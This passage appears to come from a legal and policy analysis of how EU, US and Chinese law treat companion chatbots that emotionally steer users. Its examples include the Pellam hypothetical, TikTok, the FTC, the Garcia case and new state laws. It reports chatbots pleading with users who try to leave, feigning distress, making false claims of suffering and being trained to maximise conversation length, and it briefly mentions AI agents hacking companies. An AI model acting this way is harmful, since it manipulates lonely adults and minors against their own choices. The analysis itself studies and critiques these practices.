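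The finding on professional diligence is the most useful precedent, because ACM did not need a blacklist entry that described the shop's design. An authority could similarly argue that a careful company would not let a character plead with teenagers who want to log off. Lonely adults are harder to define as a group than people under 18, but users often tell a companion that they are lonely, so its operator may know more about their vulnerability than a game company knows about a player's age.

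The second case concerns Star Stable Online, a horse game. After a complaint from the Swedish Consumers' Association, the EU's network of national consumer authorities took joint action against the game's publisher in March 2025, with the Commission coordinating. European Interest's *Commission and national authorities protect children from harmful practices in video games* lists the practices at issue, including advertisements urging children to buy in-game currency or persuade adults to buy it for them. The network also objected to time-limited offers that pressured children into buying.

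The authorities adopted a common position that these practices broke consumer law, according to BDK Advokati's *EU consumer protection authorities address harmful commercial practices affecting children in gaming*. They did not fine the publisher at that stage. They gave it a month to respond and propose remedies, according to Agence Europe's *Video games consumer protection cooperation network launches action against Star Stable Entertainment*. This procedure would work well against a companion app that sells the same character across Europe, because a complaint in one country can lead to changes in all of them.

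On the same day, the network published principles for virtual currencies in games. Under the principles, companies should give clear prices, respect the right to withdraw from a purchase, and not force players to buy currency. A companion app that sold messages or gifts for virtual coins would raise the same concerns.

In both game cases, the pressure was in an advertisement or shop that investigators could open and record. A chatbot writes a new plea for each user, so an authority would have to test it repeatedly, as the farewell audit did, or obtain the chat logs.

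### TikTok's rewards and its feed

The Commission opened its first case about rewards for using TikTok in April 2024. It concerned TikTok Lite, a version of the app released in France and Spain that gave people points toward vouchers for tasks such as watching videos. TikTok withdrew the programme and promised not to bring it back. That August the Commission made the promise legally binding and closed the case without finding that the rewards were unlawful. Relationship levels in companion apps also reward use, since people gain them by interacting with the character, but the reward is intimacy rather than vouchers.

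The cases about TikTok's main app are still open. They rest on a part of the Digital Services Act that applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok has 170 million users there, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). Services above the threshold must assess the risks they create, including risks to users' wellbeing, and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

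In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design is addictive and that the company had not properly assessed the harm it could do. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised feed. The Commission's theory is that a steady supply of new videos "rewards" people for scrolling. It cites research that this may lead to compulsive behaviour and reduce self-control (SCL, *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*, 2026). A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

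On 6 November 2026 the Commission added findings about how the feed chooses videos. The more someone watches a type of content, the more of it the feed shows them, even if it is about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* warns that this can harm mental health, especially among minors and vulnerable adults.

The remedies are the part of the case most relevant to chatbots. The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time when it recommends videos and to give more weight to what people explicitly say they want, according to Chan (2026) in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that an official said the investigation was "addressing a business model" built mainly on engagement. TikTok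 rejects these findings too. It can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of TikTok's annual revenue.

Viewing time plays the same role in TikTok's feed as continued conversation did in Chai's reward model. If the Commission can tell TikTok to stop optimising for viewing time, it could tell a large enough chatbot company to stop optimising for continued conversation. It would not have to find a manipulative message or decide how an average consumer would react to it.

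This approach also avoids a problem with the AI Act's manipulation ban, under which a company that studies its users' wellbeing may produce evidence against itself. Under the Digital Services Act, a very large service that fails to study the risk is already in breach. The Commission says TikTok identified some of the problems in its own assessments but did not analyse them properly.

On 31 August 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot on the EU's list of services that face this extra scrutiny, according to AFP's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). The Commission could therefore ask OpenAI how it assesses the risk of emotional dependence. If the listing is based on ChatGPT's search function, OpenAI could argue that the duties don't apply to conversations without a search. Pellam is far too small to be covered, although an app that sells a relationship probably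 creates more dependence per user than a general assistant.

### The AI Act since August 2026

The first reported investigation under the AI Act concerns hacking rather than manipulation. In October 2026 the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) calls this the first test of the rules. No Article 5 case over a chatbot's emotional manner is publicly known, though a national authority could be investigating a companion app without having announced it.

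One reason is that enforcement is new. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the AI Office was adding 38 people as its powers took effect in August. The team has to watch companies ranging from start-ups to OpenAI and DeepSeek, and its list of risks includes "harmful manipulation" alongside biological weapons and loss of control. The office understandably started with the hacking incidents, since OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed them in the weeks before.

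The evidence is also hard to see from outside a company. The Garante learned which user reactions Luka trained on only because it formally asked. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers in the industry, which an employee who had seen a company's A/B test results could use to report them.

Authorities also tend to have other grounds that are easier to prove. Anyone who signs up for an app can see whether it checks ages, whereas a manipulation case under the AI Act requires proof of distorted behaviour and likely significant harm. The Garante could not have used Article 5 against Luka in any case, because it was judging the service as it stood two years before the ban applied.

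When regulators rely on grounds that are easier to prove, the remedies are narrower. Luka could comply with everything the Garante ordered in 2025 by correcting its privacy policy and closing the loopholes in its age check. The published order does not require Luka to change how Replika's characters respond when a user says goodbye.

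## Law and enforcement in the United States

The United States has no general ban on manipulative AI. The main federal law that could apply to Pellam is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it. Deception and unfairness are separate offences, so the FTC needs to prove only one. States have similar consumer laws, and some have recently passed laws on companion chatbots.

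### Deception

The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) sets out three elements:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The consumers it would mislead are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect people's choice of a product or their conduct regarding it.

The FTC can prove deception without showing that a company meant to deceive anyone. It doesn't have to prove a separate injury either, because it treats materiality and injury as the same thing. If people would have chosen differently without the deception, the deception harmed them. Deception is therefore much easier to prove than a breach of Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which requires significant harm.

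Pellam's neediness is the best target for enforcement because it rests on a false claim of suffering. The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express or if the seller knew it was false. It may also presume that claims about a product's central characteristics are material, and whether a companion can suffer is surely one of those characteristics.

The operator would reply that nobody believes the character, since the FTC doesn't pursue exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, or misunderstandings confined to a few people, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But when a company aims its product at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. If Pellam's advertisements promised companionship to lonely people, the operator would have to defend the claim as a lonely person would understand it. A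 notice reading "You are talking to an AI" might not help, because it leaves open whether the AI can suffer.

Materiality could still be hard to prove. People respond to things they don't believe, as when they cry at a film, so Pellam's test can't show whether anyone stayed because they thought the character was in pain. The FTC accepts consumer surveys as evidence and could ask users what they believed and whether knowing the truth would have changed what they did.

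An urgent message is deceptive if it implies that the chatbot's character has something to tell the user when it does not. The US definition of deception covers "conduct" regarding a product as well as the choice to buy one, so the FTC could argue that staying in a chat is such conduct, without linking it to a purchase. Warmth is as hard to challenge in the US as it is under EU consumer law.

### Unfairness, lost time and dependence

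Unfairness requires no false statement, but the FTC has to prove harm. Under Section 5(n) of the Act, which *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024) quotes, a practice is unfair only if it meets three conditions:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

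The FTC explained these conditions in a 1980 policy statement. Substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. "Emotional impact and other more subjective types of harm" are not ordinarily enough. But according to two footnotes, a small harm can be substantial if it affects many people, and emotional effects might count in an extreme case if they come with clear, tangible injury. The FTC compares such a case to harassing late-night calls from debt collectors.

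Lost time fits the first footnote best. The strongest farewell hook could take up eight hours a year of a nightly user's time, which would add up to eight million hours across a million users. In FTC v. Neovi (2010), a federal appeals court held that people whose bank accounts had been drawn on with fraudulent cheques suffered substantial injury, partly because recovering the money took time and trouble. But those people were undoing a fraud, while Pellam's users were chatting with a character they had chosen, and some would say that time was well spent.

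The financial loss looks small. Pellam's settings would keep about 40,000 more of every million new users for a month. If 5% of them paid $10, the operator would earn an extra $20,000 that month, some of it from people who simply liked the warmer character.

Dependence would be substantial injury if it damaged someone's health, for example by making them lose sleep or abandon treatment, but sadness at losing a chatbot would not be. Since trials have found no average effect on wellbeing, the FTC would need evidence about the users who fared worst.

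The operator would also argue that any user can avoid the injury by closing the app. But the FTC recognizes that some sales techniques prevent people from making their own decisions. Its 1980 statement cites a case against the Arthur Murray dance studios, where teams of salesmen used emotional pressure and refused to let customers leave the room until they signed. A character that writes "No, you're not going" behaves like those salesmen but can't physically stop the user from leaving.

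The final condition favours warmth, since companion chatbots relieve loneliness at least briefly. It offers little defence for a chatbot's plea to keep talking when the user wants to sleep. The FTC also weighs the cost of a remedy, and deleting two lines from a system prompt costs almost nothing.

| Setting | Deception | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Weak case | Weak case |
| Urgency | Good case if the promise is empty | Weak, unless small losses of time count together |
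| Neediness | Good case if users believe the claim | Possible with proof of tangible harm |

### Epic Games and Amazon Prime

The FTC's biggest dark-pattern cases concern payments. In December 2022 Epic Games agreed to pay $520 million in two settlements over Fortnite, including $245 million for refunds. According to the FTC, confusing buttons led players to buy items by accident, children could buy items without their parents' consent, and Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges.

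The other $275 million was a penalty for breaking a children's privacy law. That case also included an unfairness claim that comes closer to addressing emotional harm. Fortnite connected children and teenagers with strangers through live voice and text chat by default, which exposed some of them to bullying and threats. Epic agreed to keep these features off for minors unless they or their parents turned them on. The FTC can therefore treat a default setting as unfair partly because of its psychological effects, though the danger in Fortnite came from other people rather than the game's own messages.

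In September 2025 Amazon settled an FTC case about its Prime subscription for $2.5 billion, with $1 billion as a penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC alleged that Amazon had signed people up without their informed consent and made it needlessly hard to cancel. Amazon staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking payment details before disclosing the subscription's terms. Amazon settled a few days into the trial without admitting wrongdoing.

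The FTC has practical reasons to focus on payments and cancellation. An unwanted charge is plainly an injury, and the FTC can calculate each customer's loss from the company's records. Money is also easier to recover under more specific laws, because the FTC generally can't get a fine for a first breach of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed its usual way of getting refunds through the courts. In the Amazon case, the FTC relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which allows penalties. For subscriptions sold online, the Act requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to stop recurring charges.

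That law may be the easiest to use against a needy character. If a Pellam subscriber had to cancel by telling the character, and it begged them several times to reconsider before giving them the link, the FTC could argue that the cancellation method wasn't simple. The FTC wouldn't need to decide whether anyone believed the character or became dependent on it. If the operator provided an ordinary cancel button, the character could keep pleading every bedtime without breaking this law.

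### The complaint against Replika

In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the FTC to investigate Luka over Replika. Their complaint alleges that Luka's advertising made unproven promises of therapeutic benefit, misstated research and used testimonials from people who don't exist, and that Replika is designed in ways that induce emotional dependence (Tech Justice Law Project, *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint*, 2025).

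*AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) reports allegations that Replika's characters were designed to send intimate messages early on, which Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance called "love-bombing". They were also allegedly designed to send blurred "romantic" images that led to an offer of the paid version when clicked, and to suggest upgrading at especially emotional or sexual moments.

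The blurred images and upgrade prompts fit the FTC's past cases because they lead directly to a payment. The early affection fits them less easily. A character that declares its love in the first week may be doing so too soon, but the groups would have to show that the declaration misled users or caused them substantial injury.

The FTC doesn't have to act on such complaints, and it has announced no case against Luka. Andrew Ferguson became its chairman that month. In a 2024 statement on targeted advertising, which Chow quotes, he had written that regulators should avoid creating "categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". This is a reasonable objection to policing warmth, but a weaker one to policing a false claim of suffering, because the FTC could object to the falsehood whatever the user felt.

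Other complaints have relied on simpler facts, such as whether a chatbot has a licence, which anyone can check. In June 2025, Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), signed by more than 20 groups, asked for action over characters that pose as licensed therapists. In January 2025, the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot to the Justice Department, saying it had reason to believe Snap was breaking the law or about to. The FTC gave no details of its investigation, as EPIC's *Federal Trade Commission Refers Complaint to the Justice Department* (2025) notes, so the referral offers other companies little guidance.

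### The FTC's orders to seven companies

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). Luka wasn't among them. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone, and gave the companies 45 days to reply (PPC Land, *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*).

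The inquiry mainly concerns children, but answers to some of its questions would reveal affective steering. Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots* lists questions about how companies make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, and test for harm before and after release. To answer fully, Pellam's operator would have to disclose its retention test and that it has no data on wellbeing.

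In the FTC's press release announcing the study, Ferguson said that protecting children online is a top priority, "and so is fostering innovation". The agency does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026, and no FTC case over a chatbot's emotional manner is publicly known. This pace is not unusual for the FTC, which ordered social media and video companies to answer similar questions in December 2020 and reported in September 2024.

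### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Private lawsuits have dealt more closely with how a companion chatbot behaves. The best known is Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), the company's two founders and Google. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after using the app for about ten months. He had talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*.

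Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued the main ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in 2025. The defendants had asked her to dismiss the claims before any evidence was heard. At that stage, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling establishes which claims could go forward, not what happened.

Garcia objected to several features of the app's design:

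- Characters imitated human mannerisms, such as stuttering.
- Many insisted, when asked, that they were real.
- The app didn't check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and it lacked ways to report problems.
- The company used Sewell's data to hold his attention and collect more data.

One character allegedly told Sewell that it loved him and asked him to stay faithful and ignore other women. He wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without the character. Garcia argues that developers deliberately give their systems human qualities to blur the line between fiction and reality (Law360, *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*).

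Judge Conway let nearly all the claims proceed on 21 May 2025. Under Florida law, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, but the defendants said this rule didn't apply because Character.AI was a service. Conway treated it as a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. She listed the characters' human mannerisms and the missing age checks among the design choices at issue.

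That distinction is hard to apply to an app whose main feature is conversation. Pellam's urgency setting is a design choice, but the user sees its effect as text. Law professor Eric Goldman calls the line between design and content illusory in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He is right that the line is hard to draw for a chatbot's personality. It is easier to draw for the operator's instructions, since an instruction to resist every goodbye is a design decision whatever words the model then produces.

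The claim under Florida's deceptive practices law also survived. Garcia alleged that the characters claimed to be real people and that Sewell believed them. By the same reasoning, a user who believed that Pellam's character suffered might have a claim if they could show that the belief caused them a loss. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, mainly because Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact and because the conduct was not aimed at Garcia.

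Conway also kept Google in the case, holding that it could be liable as the maker of a component if, as Garcia alleged, it had contributed technology and computing to Character.AI and helped to integrate its models. Making similar technology publicly available would not have been enough on its own. The developer of Pellam's open-weight model would therefore have a good defence if it only published the weights.

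### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

The defendants' most important argument was that the First Amendment barred all the claims. They relied on users' right to receive speech, not on any right of the chatbot. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a sales ban on behalf of young male customers. But the company also had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that it was.

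The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, and Conway asked how they were alike. In her view, speech has to express something, and she drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion about content moderation. When a company programs an algorithm to remove posts supporting a particular view, the removals reflect a human choice. If the company leaves the decision to a language model, it is less clear that any person has chosen a message.

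Under this reasoning, an operator that wrote "don't go yet" into a chatbot's prompt could argue that a person chose those words, which would strengthen its speech defence. But the prompt would also be strong evidence that the operator pressured users deliberately. If the model instead learned to plead from a reward signal, there would be less evidence of intent, but the operator would have a weaker claim that it was expressing anything.

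Critics of the ruling think Conway got the basic point wrong. Goldman argues that words strung together are speech by definition and that the real uncertainty is who the speaker is. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) says the ruling "misses the mark", and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls the ruling's First Amendment analysis cursory. Goldman also points to Angelilli v. Activision, in which an Illinois court rejected claims that the game Roblox was addictive. The court thought "addictive" was just another way of saying the game was good at drawing players in.

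Even if chatbot output is speech, the First Amendment wouldn't protect all of it. Courts don't protect misleading commercial speech, so a chatbot character's false claims made to sell a subscription would get little protection. A character's bedtime plea for the user to keep chatting is harder to classify if it sells nothing, and courts could apply a much stricter test to a law that bans such pleas because of their message.

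No higher court decided the question in Garcia's case. Dawn reports that on 7 January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, subject to final terms and the court's approval. ABC17 News reports that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not public. Conway's order therefore remains a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, which other courts may follow or ignore.

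Plaintiffs have made similar claims about general assistants. In Raine v. OpenAI, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death.

### The social media verdicts

Garcia's lawyers used an approach from earlier social media cases. US law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs in those cases targeted features such as endless scrolling, notifications and the ranking of content. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) says that *Garcia* applies the same reasoning to a chatbot. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) also describes courts applying the terms "product", "defect" and "design choices" to AI after working out how they apply to social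 media.

In March 2026 two juries accepted claims of this general kind. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used them since childhood. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties for breaking the state's consumer law, in a case that accused Meta of misleading the public and endangering children. The companies disputed the verdicts against them, which do not bind courts elsewhere.

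The Los Angeles verdict is more relevant to retention, because it means a company can owe damages for features that keep people using a product, even if no law bans those features. The plaintiff had to prove that the design harmed her, not the average user, so the maker of a companion app could lose such a case even if the app left most users unharmed. But a user who had only stayed up too late with Pellam could claim little in damages.

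Training a model to maximise conversation length is like designing an endless feed, in that the operator chooses the goal but not the message. A chatbot's plea for the user to stay is less like a feed, which scrolls the same way whatever the videos are about. The plea works through its meaning, so a speech defence is more plausible. A chatbot company would also find it harder than a social network to blame its users for the content, since its own model wrote the replies.

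### The states and Character.AI's bankruptcy

State attorneys general can investigate under their own consumer laws without waiting for the FTC. Several investigated Character.AI after Garcia sued and identified potential consumer protection and privacy violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Kentucky has filed its own complaint. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) quotes the states' allegation that the company marketed the app as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks".

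Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits, though governments can usually continue to enforce consumer law. Two days later, 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale should include protections for children and for users' privacy. The company had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, and the states feared that a buyer could reverse this. A buyer could also quickly make every companion needier, and users would have no contract that prevented it.

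The states have concentrated on the chats. The sale of Character.AI user data covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). By late November, 42 attorneys general were asking the court to block the sale, citing the privacy policy in which the company told users that it did not sell personal information for money. This is a much simpler deception case than one about a character's feelings, because the company made the promise in writing and anyone can compare it with the sale.

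The chats also matter for affective steering because a buyer could train a reward model on years of intimate conversations, as Chai did with its own logs. The states say that nothing in the proposed deal limits how the buyer uses the data. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that Oregon's attorney general secured an independent monitor to review the sale.

On 2 December, Character.AI announced that the winning bidder for its platform and models was Smirks and Pangs, a company formed in November that bid just over $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Disney won a licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) dates the hearing on whether the deals can go ahead to 7 and 8 December.

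## Laws written against emotional dependence on chatbots

Whoever buys Character.AI will have to comply with laws that didn't exist when Sewell Setzer used the app. Legislators began regulating companion chatbots specifically in late 2025, and some of the new laws mention emotional dependence or the tactics that encourage it. In a May report for the European Parliament's research service, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) found that very few countries had proposed such legislation and that the EU had no specific framework for AI companions.

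Under these laws, an authority might not have to prove the hardest parts of a case under older law, such as significant harm. If a law bans a chatbot character from pleading with users who try to leave, a transcript of the plea is nearly enough to prove a violation. The laws differ widely in whom they protect this way.

### Notices in New York and California

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and covers users of all ages. The operator of an AI companion must have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring people to crisis services. The operator must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

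Neither duty affects how needy the character is. Pellam could display the notice and have its character beg the user to stay in the next message.

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, is similar. An operator must disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a protocol on suicide and self-harm. For users it knows are minors, it must also suggest a break every three hours and take measures against sexually explicit content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

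Early versions of SB 243 went much further, requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use it more. That duty would have protected adults too, and a breach wouldn't have required deception or harm, so Pellam's retention test would have been strong evidence of one. Legislators removed the duty before passing the bill. Its wording had a weakness, since almost any improvement to a chatbot encourages people to use it more. On the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill on companion chatbots for children, saying that it might amount to a total ban on minors' use.

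Xin Yanyan's *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026) compares the New York and California laws with a draft of China's rules. Xin says the American approach lets users decide what kind of relationship they want with a chatbot and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. That is a fair description of both laws, but two other states have since gone further.

### Engagement tactics in Washington and Oregon

Washington's HB 2225, passed in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that draw minors into an emotional relationship with a companion or prolong one. The techniques include:

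- prompting a minor to come back for emotional support
- giving excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end a chat, cut down or delete the account
- asking for purchases as if the relationship depended on them

The third item closely matches replies in the farewell audit, such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" Nobody has to prove that the minor believed the character, stayed longer or was harmed. Intent matters for some items, such as praise, which counts only if someone designed it to have that effect. The phrase "reasonable measures" protects an operator whose model occasionally produces a prohibited reply despite careful testing, but it would be little help to one that had written the plea into the system prompt.

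A breach counts as a violation of Washington's consumer protection law, so the attorney general and private individuals can sue. Oregon's SB 1546, also passed in 2026 and effective from the same date, restricts unpredictable rewards and simulated distress when a minor leaves. It lets people sue for $1,000 per violation.

Both states' bans on tactics protect only minors. Pellam's operator could keep all three settings for any user it had no reason to think was under 18. Yet the farewell experiments, in which the same kinds of plea delayed people from leaving, used adult participants.

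Bills in Congress also focus on minors. A US Senate bill (2026) published on Senator Jon Husted's website in July names "creating emotional dependency" and simulating a romantic relationship with a minor. Whitford (2026) describes a bill by two House Democrats that would make companies switch off harmful features for under-18s and keep checking whether their chatbots encourage emotional dependence. *CHATBOT Act* (2026), the Senate Commerce Committee's summary of another bill, points to companies' use of rewards, nudges and notifications. None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026.

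ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues against several ideas behind such bills. It advises legislators not to regulate time limits, "scapegoat sycophancy" or perpetuate what it calls the addiction narrative, and recommends parental controls and more research instead. The advice on time limits has some merit, because an hour with a chatbot can be well or badly spent. But it doesn't rebut the case for Washington's third item, which concerns what a character does once a child has decided to stop.

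### Article 14 of the EU KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, short for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy" (European Commission, *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

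The proposal is less strict than that. Article 14 would require providers to avoid features and behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). A friendly character unlikely to have this effect would remain lawful.

The word "likely" means that an authority would not have to prove intent or wait for a child to become dependent. The AI Act's ban on exploiting children also covers likely effects, but it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, while Article 14 requires only a likely dependency.

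The duty would cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps, if minors can use them. This avoids arguments about which products are companions. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) supports that choice. It finds no meaningful policy distinction between a product sold as a companion and a chatbot that people use as one, and it attributes the harms to the underlying technology and the design features.

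Article 14 would also bar a chatbot, by default, from using what a minor had said in earlier conversations, or any analysis of it, except where necessary for safety. This would make it harder for a character to act hurt about a quarrel from the day before. The exception matters because a child who mentioned suicide last night may need the chatbot to take that into account today. It also requires the provider to keep at least some of the history and decide which parts count as safety information.

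Providers would have to assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards, but micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring. This exemption is a poor fit for companion apps because many come from small companies. A start-up could test a chatbot character for a few weeks, release it and never check whether users became dependent over the following year.

Article 14 sets no minimum age, though the same proposal would generally bar children under 13 from having social media accounts. Parents would control access to chatbots through parental tools. In 2025, the European Parliament had asked for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents agreed, according to its *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*.

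In *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, Galissaire (2026) uses a YouGov survey of French families to question the reliance on parents. About 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds reported using general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, but only 26% of parents thought their children did. Among teenagers who used AI companions, 59% said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general-purpose tools. Galissaire notes that this measures how teenagers feel about their use, not whether they are addicted. It is still relevant to retention because it shows use beyond what teenagers say they want.

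The proposal could affect Pellam even though its operator sells only to adults. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the duties would apply by default unless the provider had established through age assurance that a user was over 18. In Euronews' *The EU KIDS Act* (2026), lawyer Peter Caddock makes a similar point about services not aimed at children. An adult who never passed an age check would therefore get the version made safe for minors. Pellam's operator would have a strong reason to check everyone's age and carry on as before with those who passed.

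The national authorities and the AI Office that enforce the AI Act would also supervise chatbots under the KIDS Act. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, so it is not yet binding.

### Where attachment becomes dependence

Roeingh mainly objects that nobody knows where to draw the line that Article 14 depends on. A child may come back to the same companion every day and find it comforting without obvious harm. The problem may begin when the character acts upset at goodbyes, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. Age makes the line even harder to draw, because a design that barely affects a 17-year-old may strongly affect a 10-year-old.

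It is also unclear what counts as simulating a relationship. A chatbot can feel like a friend without calling itself one if it is steadily empathetic and agreeable. Roeingh adds that such behaviour can come from training, which Article 14 doesn't expressly mention. I think this gap is smaller than it looks, because the duty covers a system's behaviour, so a provider couldn't excuse a clingy chatbot by saying that the model learned to act that way on its own.

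Proving dependence is the harder problem. Roeingh imagines a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them and invites them to come back and talk. Each message looks harmless alone, and any dependence develops over weeks. An auditor who sends 200 goodbyes from new accounts would not see that dependence. The provider would see it if it followed the same children for long enough, but Article 14 requires the provider to predict the result before release.

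The research is little help in making that prediction. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial comes closest to testing whether a warmer manner creates dependence, but it included only adults. Both sides could also cite the trial, a provider for its finding on wellbeing and an authority for its finding on attachment.

Washington's list avoids much of this difficulty by naming behaviours. Anyone can check whether a character feigns abandonment when a child logs off. But a companion could make a child dependent through patience and kindness while using hardly any of the listed techniques. Article 14 might cover that companion, though only if someone can show that dependence was likely. The two approaches would work well together, with a short list of banned tactics and a general duty for whatever the list leaves out.

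In its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026), the Future of Life Institute welcomes the decision to put companions and general chatbots under one set of rules, and wants the protections to be clearly defined and independently verified. Independent checks would be important because a provider that sells companionship would otherwise judge for itself whether its product creates too much companionship.

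### China's rules for adults and minors

China's rules are the exception to the focus on minors. Its Cyberspace Administration and four other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) on 10 April, effective 15 July. The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and education if these don't involve such interaction.

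Several of the rules protect users of any age:

- **Article 8(5)** bans pandering to users excessively in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships.
- **Article 8(6)** bans using psychological manipulation or similar methods to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests.
- **Article 10** bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence.
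- **Article 18** requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and a prominent notice that the content comes from AI when a user shows signs of excessive dependence.
- **Article 19** requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and bans obstructing the exit by continuing the interaction.

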